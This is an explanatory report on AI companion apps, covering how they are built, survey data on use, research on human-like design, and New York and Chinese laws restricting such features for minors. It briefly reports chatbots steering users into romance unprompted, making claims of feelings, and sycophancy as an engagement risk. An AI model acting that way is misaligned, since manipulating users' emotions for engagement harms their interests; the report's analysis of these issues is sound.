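# Emotionally engaging AI companions: user demand, commercial pressure and legal limits on human-like design

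## What AI companions are and who uses them

An AI companion is an AI system designed or used for an ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationship with its user. People treat these systems as friends, romantic partners, mentors or characters in a shared story, and mostly talk to them by typing, though many products also offer voice calls. Some companions are sold for this purpose, such as Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and, in China, ByteDance's Maoxiang. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, that some people also turn to for company. Researchers use the term loosely. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term that includes personal advice, emotional support and role-play. Estimates of how many people have a companion vary widely depending on which of these uses researchers count.

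### How a chatbot becomes a companion

Almost every current companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes a reply by making these predictions repeatedly. After this initial training, developers apply preference training, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) points out that these ratings usually concern short, isolated exchanges, whereas people use the finished system for weeks or months.

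The result is a polite assistant with no particular identity. Turning it into a companion takes a few additions, most of them technically simple.

The first addition is a persona. The app's maker or the user writes a description of a character (name, age, temperament, past, way of speaking), and the app places it before the conversation every time the model generates a reply. The model continues the text in keeping with the description, so the same model can produce a shy student for one customer and a sarcastic pirate for another. In Nomi, users write much of the description in free-text boxes. Paradot, another app that Rauh and colleagues examined, gives each character a job, a city, an age, a list of likes and a photo gallery.

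Memory requires more software, because a language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. The app has to save past chats, or short notes drawn from them (the user's job, a sister's name, a bad week in March), and add the relevant ones to the text the model receives before it replies. The user doesn't see this process, but it lets the character ask how the sister is doing.

A separate program turns the companion's written reply into speech, and another generates pictures or animates a figure on the screen. Replika shows its character in a room the user can decorate and keeps a "diary" for the character. Rauh and colleagues argue that the diary and the memory features reinforce an illusion that the character goes on living while the app is closed.

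Companion apps can also message users first. A model generates text only in response to input, so the developer writes a rule that triggers an opening line, for example after a day without a visit, and the app sends it as a phone notification. In Linky, an app that mixes AI characters with what appear to be human users, users receive messages from senders they have never contacted.

Dedicated apps combine these parts in different ways. Replika allows a single companion, which the user customises at length. Nomi also centres on one relationship but lets subscribers create more. HiWaifu and Linky work more like Character.AI, with large catalogues of characters to browse, many of them the work of other users. General-purpose assistants have meanwhile acquired most of the same equipment: ChatGPT has a memory, a voice and adjustable personality settings. The technical line between the two kinds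 of product is therefore thin, and what separates them is mainly what the company advertises and what the user does with it. (Lawmakers have had to draw the line somewhere, and have drawn it in different places.)

### From ELIZA to the chatbots of 2026

The history of AI companions starts with ELIZA, a program published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn it into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, it asked them to say more about their family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Researchers still call it the "ELIZA effect" when people read understanding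 into a machine's output.

For decades afterwards, most chatbots were curiosities or customer-service tools. In 2014, Microsoft released XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, inside popular messaging apps in China. It was designed for conversation rather than for completing tasks, and it eventually reached hundreds of millions of users.

Replika followed in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Replika offered each user a companion that would learn about them through conversation. The pandemic increased demand for the app. Rauh and colleagues report that half a million people downloaded it in April 2020, its largest monthly gain up to then.

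Character.AI and ChatGPT both opened to the public in late 2022, with language models fluent enough to hold a conversation on almost anything. Start-ups could now build companions on other companies' models. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Such counts vary with the method used, and their own search, which covered only Android apps, listed just over 130. Large AI companies also added companion-like features to their general assistants. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and xAI added animated characters to Grok in 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier.

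### How many people use AI for company

The same survey contains the narrowest of the recent measures, because Pew asked people which purposes on a list they ever used chatbots for. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% of US adults named companionship and 10% emotional support or advice, compared with 42% for searching for information.

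Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classified 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", nearly seven times Pew's figure. Most of the gap comes from the definition. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, screened 4,031 people and counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These include companionship when lonely and romantic chat, but also personal advice and simple amusement, so someone who once asked ChatGPT for a funny poem could qualify. Only 20% of these "companion users" had turned to AI when they felt lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those groups make up about 5% and between 2% and 3% of all adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. A somewhat larger group, 31% of the companion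 users or roughly 8% of adults online, consider their chatbot a friend.

Before an experiment on relationships with AI, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, a sample chosen to match the census. A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. The pattern was similar in the American Elon sample, where 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Counting only companion app customers would therefore miss most of the people who use AI for company.

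Rauh and colleagues cite a much higher figure, from a global survey of June 2025 in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. That is seven times Pew's share for a similar-sounding use, and differences between countries probably don't explain the whole gap. Totals of registered users are also hard to interpret, because they don't show how many people came back. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI have together gathered hundreds of millions of users, but My AI is part of a messaging app that people open for other reasons.

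Surveys of teenagers give conflicting figures for the use of AI companions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media, covers companions "on platforms like CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi, Replika". Rauh and colleagues report its much-quoted finding that, of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had used AI companions at least once and 52% used them regularly. Yet Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), published some months later, found that only 64% of 1,458 teenagers of the same ages used chatbots of any kind, a category that includes companions. The two organisations drew different samples and worded their questions differently, but the likeliest explanation is that many teenagers in the first survey had ordinary assistants in mind. A better guide from that survey is the 33% who used companions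 for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance, though this is still well above Pew's figures for particular uses. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, gives those figures as 12% for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

In the broadest recent study of young people, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault opens the article by writing that 33% "had an AI companion", which implies an ongoing relationship, although some of them may have tried it only once. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends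 rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was in the middle of the scale.

There are hardly any figures on younger children's use of AI for companionship. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on Common Sense Media's survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The survey asked about AI use in free time, so it also counts children who have only tried an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT and weren't looking for company. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

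The surveys differ less on who uses AI companions than on how many people do. Users are younger than average. In the Elon survey, 36% of adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were companion users, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those 65 and older. Pew found that one in five adults under 30 got emotional support from chatbots, twice the share for all adults. In the Elon survey, men (30%) were somewhat more likely than women (24%) to be companion users. Frequent chatbot users were also more likely to use AI for company. Two thirds of daily users met Elon's definition of a companion user, compared with 35% of those who used a chatbot a few times a month.

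A cautious estimate from these surveys is that about one in twenty US adults uses AI for companionship, and that several times as many have at some time turned to it for comfort or personal advice. Around a third of people in their teens and early twenties have tried it as a companion. None of the surveys followed the same people over time, so they can't show how many of those who try it become attached.

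Many of these users want a system that is warm, remembers them and behaves like a friend, and companies profit from supplying it. These human-like features may also foster dependence or help companies manipulate customers. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes how China drafted rules for "anthropomorphic" AI at the end of 2025 because of these concerns. California and New York have passed laws of their own. The dispute is over how far the law should restrict features that people choose and say they like.

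## Human-like design: which features count and how laws define them

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. People do this with pets, cars and the weather, and readily with software that talks. Human-like (or anthropomorphic) design covers the choices that lead users to see a system this way, such as giving a chatbot a name or letting it describe its childhood. Anyone who wants to restrict such design has to decide which choices count. Researchers have drawn up several lists of human-like features, and legislators have written definitions that only partly match them.

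### Features that make a chatbot seem human

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 features that can make robots, voice assistants or chatbots seem human. For *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 chatbot replies from actual conversations. The replies came from news articles, social media and research papers that described a chatbot as human-like or harmful. The researchers marked every phrase a reader might take as a sign of humanness and sorted the phrases into types. Most items on the two lists fit under the eight headings below. The examples come from the same two papers, and any product named produced the quoted words in a real conversation.

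| Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim of feeling | "I felt hurt and angry" (Microsoft's Bing Chat) |
| Claim of a life history | "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger" |
| Opinion | "I don't think Microsoft has made a mess of Bing" (Bing Chat) |
| First-person pronoun | "I'm available to help you anytime" |
| Self-disclosure | "Someone also refused me today" (XiaoIce, to a user who had just been turned down) |
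| Memory | "I remember you telling me you were a fan of this band" |
| Voice and avatar | Replika's customisable figure on the screen, or a voice assistant's realistic speech |
| Relationship role | "You're my best friend" |

Developers choose some of these features deliberately, such as the name, the voice or the "typing" icon that appears before a reply. Other features emerge without a deliberate choice, because language models learn from text that people wrote about their own lives. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogues in common training sources, which found that a fifth contained statements that would seem human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. A law that applies only to what a company "designed" may not cover features learned this way.

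*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most inclusive of the lists. It sorts 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public archive, plus answers to 100 of the researchers' own prompts, into 17 behaviours. Direct questions about feelings often produced a disclaimer, but asking the model to play a character usually avoided this, and companion apps also have the model play a character. The coders interpreted the replies so broadly that almost any chatbot reply would count as human-like in some way. For example, they classed "I see", at the start of some advice about a blocked website, as a hint that the system has a body.

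DeVrio and colleagues point out that even "I'm just a language model!" can make a system seem more human, because it suggests a speaker able to assess itself. They decline to draw a hard line between human-like and other language because they see anthropomorphism as a perception that varies from person to person. Legislators who want to regulate human-like design have to draw that line.

### Why people respond socially to machines

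In experiments published in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them despite knowing that they were machines. Researchers call this finding "computers are social actors". In one experiment, participants rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did.

Akbulut and colleagues summarise the usual psychological explanation. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge, mostly without noticing, when something behaves in a remotely human way. The tendency is stronger when people want to predict what a thing will do or want company. In one study, researchers made some participants more aware of their loneliness, and those participants saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like. The people most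 drawn to a companion may therefore also be the most responsive to its human-like features.

Later researchers revised the 1994 finding. They argue that people adjust how socially they behave to the cues a particular device gives, rather than applying one social script to all technology. The revision matters for regulation because, if it is right, removing human-like features should weaken people's social response. Removing them would achieve nothing if people treated every machine as a person regardless of its cues.

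### Scoring human-likeness over a conversation

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, developed a way to count the cues and then checked whether they affect people. Their test covers 14 behaviours in four groups:

- claims to be a person (sentience, a personal history, relationships, the word "I")
- claims to have inner states (desires, emotions, the capacity to set goals)
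- claims to have a body (a physical form, movement, senses)
- relationship-building (empathy, validating what the user feels, relating to it, and openly mentioning a friendship or romance with the user).

No human takes part in the conversations. One language model plays the user and opens with one of 960 prompts. In a typical one, the "user" complains of burnout, recalls that life was more fun in childhood, and asks what the chatbot most enjoyed doing as a kid. The chatbot answers, the simulated user responds, and they continue for five turns, which yields 4,800 replies per chatbot. Three other models then judge every reply for each behaviour. Each judge gives its verdict three times, the most frequent verdict becomes its vote, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two judges find it. (The pronouns need no judge, since software can simply count them.)

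The four chatbots in the study, all from 2024, showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Relationship-building was the most common kind, followed by first-person pronouns. Conversations about friendship contained the most human-like behaviour. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's opening reply. After a human-like reply, such as one that mentioned an emotion or a body, a chatbot was more likely to do something human-like in its next reply. A regulator who tested a chatbot with single questions would miss much of this behaviour. But the frequencies don't show how common it is in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to draw it out.

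To test whether the score predicts what people perceive, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini, one instructed to show the behaviours often and the other rarely. Participants rated the first version 4 and the second 3.25 on a five-point scale of human-likeness. They were also more likely to describe the first in words that suit a person. The cues had an effect, but because the versions differed in all four groups of behaviour at once, the experiment can't show how much claiming to have feelings contributes compared with, say, using the word "I". A legislator choosing which features to prohibit would want to know that.

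### Warmth, personalisation and sycophancy

A system can be warm, personalised or sycophantic without seeming human. A form with the line "Take your time, there are no wrong answers" is warm, but people are unlikely to think it has feelings. A music service that learns a listener's taste personalises its suggestions. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and a program with no persona would do this if it labelled every essay "outstanding". A system can also seem human without any of these traits. In an exchange that DeVrio and colleagues collected, Bing Chat told one user, "You are being persistent and annoying. I don't want to talk to you anymore."

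Research measures sometimes count supportive behaviour as human-like. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, include empathy and validation among human-like behaviours. Validation and pronoun use were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of the replies from all four chatbots. Their finding that popular assistants are similarly human-like therefore largely means that these assistants are supportive and call themselves "I".

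Memory is a borderline case. An assistant that leaves meat out of a vegetarian's recipes uses stored information much as the music service does. If it writes "I remember you telling me", it presents the same information as a recollection and suggests that it shares a past with the user.

Karami and colleagues doubt that designers can separate the good from the bad in human-like design. They describe an "empathy paradox", in which the supportive replies that users may value most also pose the greatest ethical risks. They are probably right about replies that profess affection. But a reply such as "That sounds exhausting" offers support without claiming that the system feels anything, so it would still be allowed under a rule aimed at claims of feeling such as "My heart aches for you".

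### How the laws define their subject

New York's first law on the subject, in force since November 2025, defines AI companions narrowly. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must meet all three conditions, because the law joins them with "and".

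None of the conditions covers what the machine claims about itself. Read literally, the definition leaves out a character that has an invented childhood and professes love but never asks about the user's feelings unprompted. It also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, an exemption the maker of a general-purpose assistant could try to use. Most people who use AI for company use such assistants, so the law may leave out much of what it was meant to regulate.

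The state's second law goes to the other extreme. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a chatbot interacts with someone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* identifies the signed version as Senate Bill 9051B. That text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with "a natural language interface" that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs".

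That wording doesn't mention emotion, relationships or human-likeness, so it fits ChatGPT as well as a program that answers questions about tax forms. The law also covers everything that meets the 2025 definition of an AI companion, but it omits that definition's exclusions and has narrower exemptions of its own. A customer-service bot, for example, is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The law addresses human-likeness later, in its list of prohibited features.

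The legislature added the word "companion" after the bill was introduced, without narrowing its scope. The January 2026 version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), used the same definition for an "advanced chatbot".

The original bill listed the use of personal pronouns, including "I", "my" and "me", to describe the chatbot as an unsafe feature, but the enacted law does not ban them. The research supports this change. Ibrahim and colleagues call first-person pronouns relatively innocuous, and all four chatbots in their study used them in more than half of their replies. A ban would have forced companies to rewrite the ordinary speech of almost every chatbot that minors use, with no evidence that the pronoun by itself does harm. The enacted law still prohibits suggesting to minors that the system experiences human emotions, so a chatbot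 may not tell them "I was so worried about you".

Business groups had criticized both the pronoun ban and the definition. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memorandum opposing an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council, a New York employers' association, argued that the definition would cover homework tools, reading apps, coding assistants and shopping assistants, none of which pose the dangers of companion chatbots. It pointed out that a shopping assistant that wrote "I found three options for you" would be providing an unsafe feature. The Council also objected that the bill had no exemption for education.

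Some of these objections are overstated. The bill prohibited features, so a homework tool without them could have kept serving children, despite the Council's warning that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. The bill also already exempted systems that only provide information about a business's products, which would have covered many shopping assistants. The central objection still applies to the enacted law, however, because the legislature kept the definition. It added an exemption for systems limited to efficiency, research or technical assistance, but none that names education.

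The wide definition covers the general-purpose assistants that the 2025 law may not cover. But it also means that the maker of a reading app has to check its product against a list written for companions.

Five other states have definitions almost as wide. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the 12 state laws passed by September 2026, before New York's second one. Most apply only to bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video, a description that fits every chatbot. All five make exceptions for business uses or for narrow functions such as a limited feature in a video game, so their reach depends heavily on how courts and regulators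 interpret the exceptions.

China started with a wide definition and narrowed it. The December 2025 draft covered services that simulate human personality traits, thinking and communication styles and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Singer and Sheehan observed that nearly every public chatbot could fit that description, since most will discuss feelings if the user brings them up. The final rules, which came out in April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, require the emotional interaction to be continuing. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026) translates this requirement as "sustained". Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, translates it as "ongoing" and lists customer-service bots among the services the rules exclude.

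The extra word shifts the question from what a chatbot can do to what it regularly provides, but it doesn't settle what makes an interaction emotional. Singer and Sheehan describe a test that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards, proposed before the final text appeared. A dialogue would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and the replies follow a "structured empathetic style". The test would be easiest to apply to products with a separate emotion-recognition component. A language model can respond to a sad message without one, so an inspector might struggle to tell whether recognition was "active". In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese journal article on regulating these services more precisely, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) conclude that the final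 rules still need a better definition of their core concept, and recommend a general description followed by a list of examples.

### Four hard cases

The laws' definitions differ enough that an AI maths tutor that writes "I'm so glad you got it!" may be covered by one law but not another. New York's 2025 law doesn't cover the tutor unless it also remembers its pupils, asks about their feelings unprompted and discusses their private lives. China's rules probably don't cover it either, because a cheerful remark after a correct answer is hardly ongoing emotional interaction. New York's 2026 law does cover it as an AI companion, unless it sticks to maths so strictly that it qualifies as technical or research assistance. If the tutor is covered and the pupil is under 18, saying "glad" even once could break the law's ban on suggesting human emotions, which applies "at any point" in an interaction.

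A shop's customer-service bot may introduce itself as Sophie and apologise for a late parcel. A human name is on Akbulut and colleagues' list of human-like features, but both of New York's laws have exceptions for customer service, the five states have exceptions for business uses, and China's rules don't cover such bots. However, a bot that runs on a general-purpose model with a few lines of instructions may also comfort a teenager who writes about a break-up. That shows it can respond outside its purpose, so the shop loses its exemption under New York's 2026 law.

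Game characters have claimed feelings and life histories for decades, usually in lines written by people. New York's 2026 law covers only generative AI, so it doesn't apply to fixed scripts. But if a language model writes the lines of an innkeeper who misses her late husband, the law covers her as a companion. It has no exemption for games, and its ban on posing as someone human or alive expressly includes fictional characters. The five states may exempt the innkeeper as a limited game feature. In China, the outcome would depend on whether players visit her for a quest or for regular comfort. The Chinese approach fits this case best because it is based on the relationship between player and character rather than the technology behind the dialogue.

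In the last case, the assistant remembers personal information but doesn't claim to be human. A 16-year-old tells a general-purpose assistant in March that her father has died. In June it asks her, unprompted, how she is coping. The question has the features listed in New York's 2025 definition, though the assistant's maker could reply that it never designed the product to simulate a relationship. A single question probably isn't "ongoing" enough to fall under China's rules. New York's 2026 law applies, and it bars the assistant from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The same provision would also cover an assistant that never mentioned the death but used its knowledge of it to avoid suggesting Father's Day presents to her.

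## Why people want a human-like companion

Most of what researchers know about users' reasons comes from interviews. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) used "uses and gratifications" theory, an approach to studying what people hope to get from media such as a newspaper, programme or app, and whether they get it. They interviewed 20 adults from Reddit forums about AI companions, who had used one for four months to five years. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13, all with companions on general-purpose assistants or similar systems. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in intimate relationships with AI. Nearly all were women, and most were found through the Chinese social platform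 rednote.

All three teams recruited from enthusiast communities, so people who tried a companion and got bored are mostly missing from their samples. The interviews can show which needs exist but not how common each one is.

### Needs that a patient listener could meet

Many interviewees wanted to be heard, including some with plenty of company. One recently divorced participant of Eom and Renner's dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but still missed deeper conversation. Another had a husband at home but had lost their father, the only person they felt had really understood them.

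Others wanted to speak without being judged. An autistic participant told Eom and Renner that people react badly to oversharing, and that some things felt safer to tell an AI. Five of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed named the lack of judgement as a benefit. A participant in Pang and colleagues' study said that a human partner would expect them to be positive and love life, whereas the AI could see their laziness too.

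Some people also value AI companions for being available at any hour. Two unrelated studies each include someone who turns to an AI at 2 a.m. The one in Eom and Renner's study has recurring worries that feel too repetitive to bring to friends. The other, in *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, values his instant replies. Availability matters more when people are ill. One of Eom and Renner's participants described waking at night unsure whether an asthma attack or an anxiety attack was starting, with no friend or therapist to call. At that moment, accurate medical information would matter more than warmth. Another participant used an AI to track symptoms and moods between medical appointments.

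To meet these needs, a listener has to follow what the user says, remember it, answer at once and never tire of the subject. It doesn't obviously have to claim feelings or a childhood. Some users want only a listener like this. One participant described Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, as a coping tool to stop using once a stressful period was over. Another talked to a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months, then deleted it after learning to do the same thinking alone.

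In practice, though, a listener and a companion are hard to separate. Eom and Renner argue that users come to experience technical functions as qualities of a relationship, so that stored notes feel like being known and a server that is always on feels like someone who is always there. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees regarded the standard Claude model, with no added persona, as a companion, so removing the persona won't stop everyone from forming a bond. Some people also want company more than a listener. Human-like detail was part of what the women in *Fast-Food Intimacy* wanted. They said that the pauses, laughter and breathing in the AI boyfriend's voice changed the experience from typing into software to being with someone.

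### Needs that depend on a character

Romance depends on human-like design more than any other use, because people want a lover to express feelings for them. One participant in Pang and colleagues' study described a scene, played out in words, in which her AI partner took her to an amusement park, set off fireworks and proposed with a ring. Some people in such relationships also have a human partner, including ten of the 30 participants in that study and five of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed.

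Erotic role-play is harder to study because researchers tend to report it discreetly. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) collected interviews and diaries from 16 people who had an AI romance between the ages of 18 and 25. They analysed the sexually explicit accounts but chose not to quote them. In Eom and Renner's study, one participant's contact with an AI became less frequent and much less sexual after marriage. A milder attachment remained, "like a little zoo that lives in my computer".

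Some people come to want an AI romance only after they encounter the product. None of Lee and colleagues' interviewees set out to find one. Several first used the chatbot for job applications or creative writing, and in some cases it introduced the romance by suddenly calling the user "wife" or itself the user's "boyfriend". In China, 21 of Pang and colleagues' 30 participants mentioned a content creator who had documented her relationship with a ChatGPT persona, and one recalled seeing advertisements for AI partners everywhere. These users' feelings may be just as strong as those of people who sought a romance, but companies can't claim that they only supply what people were already looking for.

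People who play with fictional characters also need the character, and they usually know it is fictional. Pang and colleagues borrow the term "magic circle" from game studies, where it means a space in which players agree to treat make-believe as real. One participant called herself the director and the AI her actor, and rewrote its lines when it strayed from the story. Another said that analysing the algorithm ruins the romance. A rule against AI companions claiming to have feelings would interfere with a fiction these users knowingly chose. However, about half of the participants described a relationship that had blurred the line between virtual and real or moved from one to the other.

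A chatbot can offer some forms of comfort in grief with just memory and some tact, but others require it to play a character. One of Eom and Renner's participants had a chatbot with stored memories of someone who had died, and found it comforting when the chatbot mentioned that person. One of Pang and colleagues' participants built an imitation of her dead grandmother. At first it produced stock phrases about early bedtimes, but then one reply made her burst into tears as she crossed the street, because it felt as if her grandmother were speaking.

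People who use an AI to practise for human contact also need it to play a character, at least during the exercise. One of Eom and Renner's participants built a simulator to rehearse social situations with characters who behave differently in relationships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes a user who practised romantic conversation with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. An AI can play such a part without claiming to love the user after the exercise ends.

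It is less clear how well such practice prepares anyone for dealing with real people. A man in Pang and colleagues' study chose a character whose unspoken thoughts appear on the screen. On an imaginary trip to a hot pot restaurant, he read that she wanted beef tripe and ordered it, and she praised him for remembering. He complained that his former girlfriend had always made him guess.

### How people rate AI empathy, with and without a label

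Experiments can test whether "being heard" requires a human, or something that resembles one. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Without labels, participants rated the AI's replies 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale and preferred them 74% of the time. When labels showed who wrote each reply, the AI's lead fell to 0.38 points, and participants preferred its replies 62% of the time.

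The result is striking but narrow. The participants judged comfort offered to someone else, and the five crisis volunteers, who normally work by telephone, had to respond in writing.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how labelling a reply as human or AI affects people's response to it, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the main design, people described an emotional experience of their own and received an AI-written reply, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written it. Those who believed this rated the reply as more empathic. According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where some of the researchers work, the label hardly mattered when a reply mainly showed understanding. When a reply expressed shared feeling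 or concern, people valued it more if they thought it was human. Many chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI one immediately, and some would wait just for a person to read their story without answering.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a similar penalty for medical advice. Participants rated advice as less empathic when its label named an AI as the author, and ratings were about as low when the label named both a human and an AI.

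Not every experiment finds a strong label effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for someone facing a break-up. The label made no significant difference in their first experiment, which had a final sample of 641. But the researchers had excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions, so the label may have been too easy to miss. In the second experiment, with 500 participants and a reminder on every page, the AI label lowered ratings for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of five and for shared emotion from 3.41 to 3.08. The AI's advice still scored higher than the human advice on overall quality, 4.05 to 3.46, whichever label it carried.

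The experiments suggest that people think somewhat less of a reply when it is labelled as AI, especially where it claims to share a feeling, but that good wording often makes up for this. They are also relevant to design, because readers found the model in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments compassionate even though it had no name, face or invented past, and no memory of the person it was answering. The researchers had only asked it for an appropriate empathetic response. Festor and colleagues' results are less useful on this point, because the team selected the advice that earlier readers had found most human.

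All these experiments used single replies, and people may value different things after months with the same character. One participant in Pang and colleagues' study said she knows her AI partner is a server somewhere, but that the butterflies she feels are real.

### Three senses of demand

"Demand" for human-like companions can mean three different things: what people say they want, for instance in a survey; what they choose when they use a companion, which a company can count in messages and minutes; or what they endorse on reflection, once they know what the product has done for them and how it has affected the rest of their lives.

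People can choose human empathy yet rate an AI's empathy higher, even within an hour. In four studies, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants decide whether a person or an AI would respond to a difficult or happy situation. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard. In the fourth study, 148 people described situations from their own lives, and the pattern held, though the AI's lead was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. A sizeable minority of these participants, about a quarter, chose the AI most of the time.

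This paradox, as Wenger and colleagues call it, has some ordinary explanations. The human replies came from strangers, so the experiments don't show that people would rate an AI above a close friend. Participants may also have picked the AI for situations where they expected it to do well.

A high rating straight after a reply is still not the same as endorsement on reflection, and a company that measured only minutes of use would also misjudge what users think of their companions. The young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study used theirs heavily and reported comfort and better social skills, but they also described the relationship as a drug they couldn't quit and said they had become less interested in romance with people. The participant who deleted the therapeutic chatbot after six months counted that as a success.

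Suppose a student called Lena says in a March survey that after a bad day she would rather talk to a friend than to an AI, and she means it. In May she spends 50 minutes a night with Adam, an AI companion that says it misses her during lectures. In August, after some time away from the app, she decides she wants to keep the conversations about her anxiety, a subject her friends had grown tired of, and drop the long romantic goodnights that kept her awake.

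After thinking it over, Lena wants a companion that listens, remembers what she says and ends their conversations earlier at night, without the romance. Another user could think it over just as carefully and keep the romance. A legislator who saw only the survey might conclude that Lena wouldn't miss Adam, while his maker, with only the usage data, might conclude that she wants more of him.

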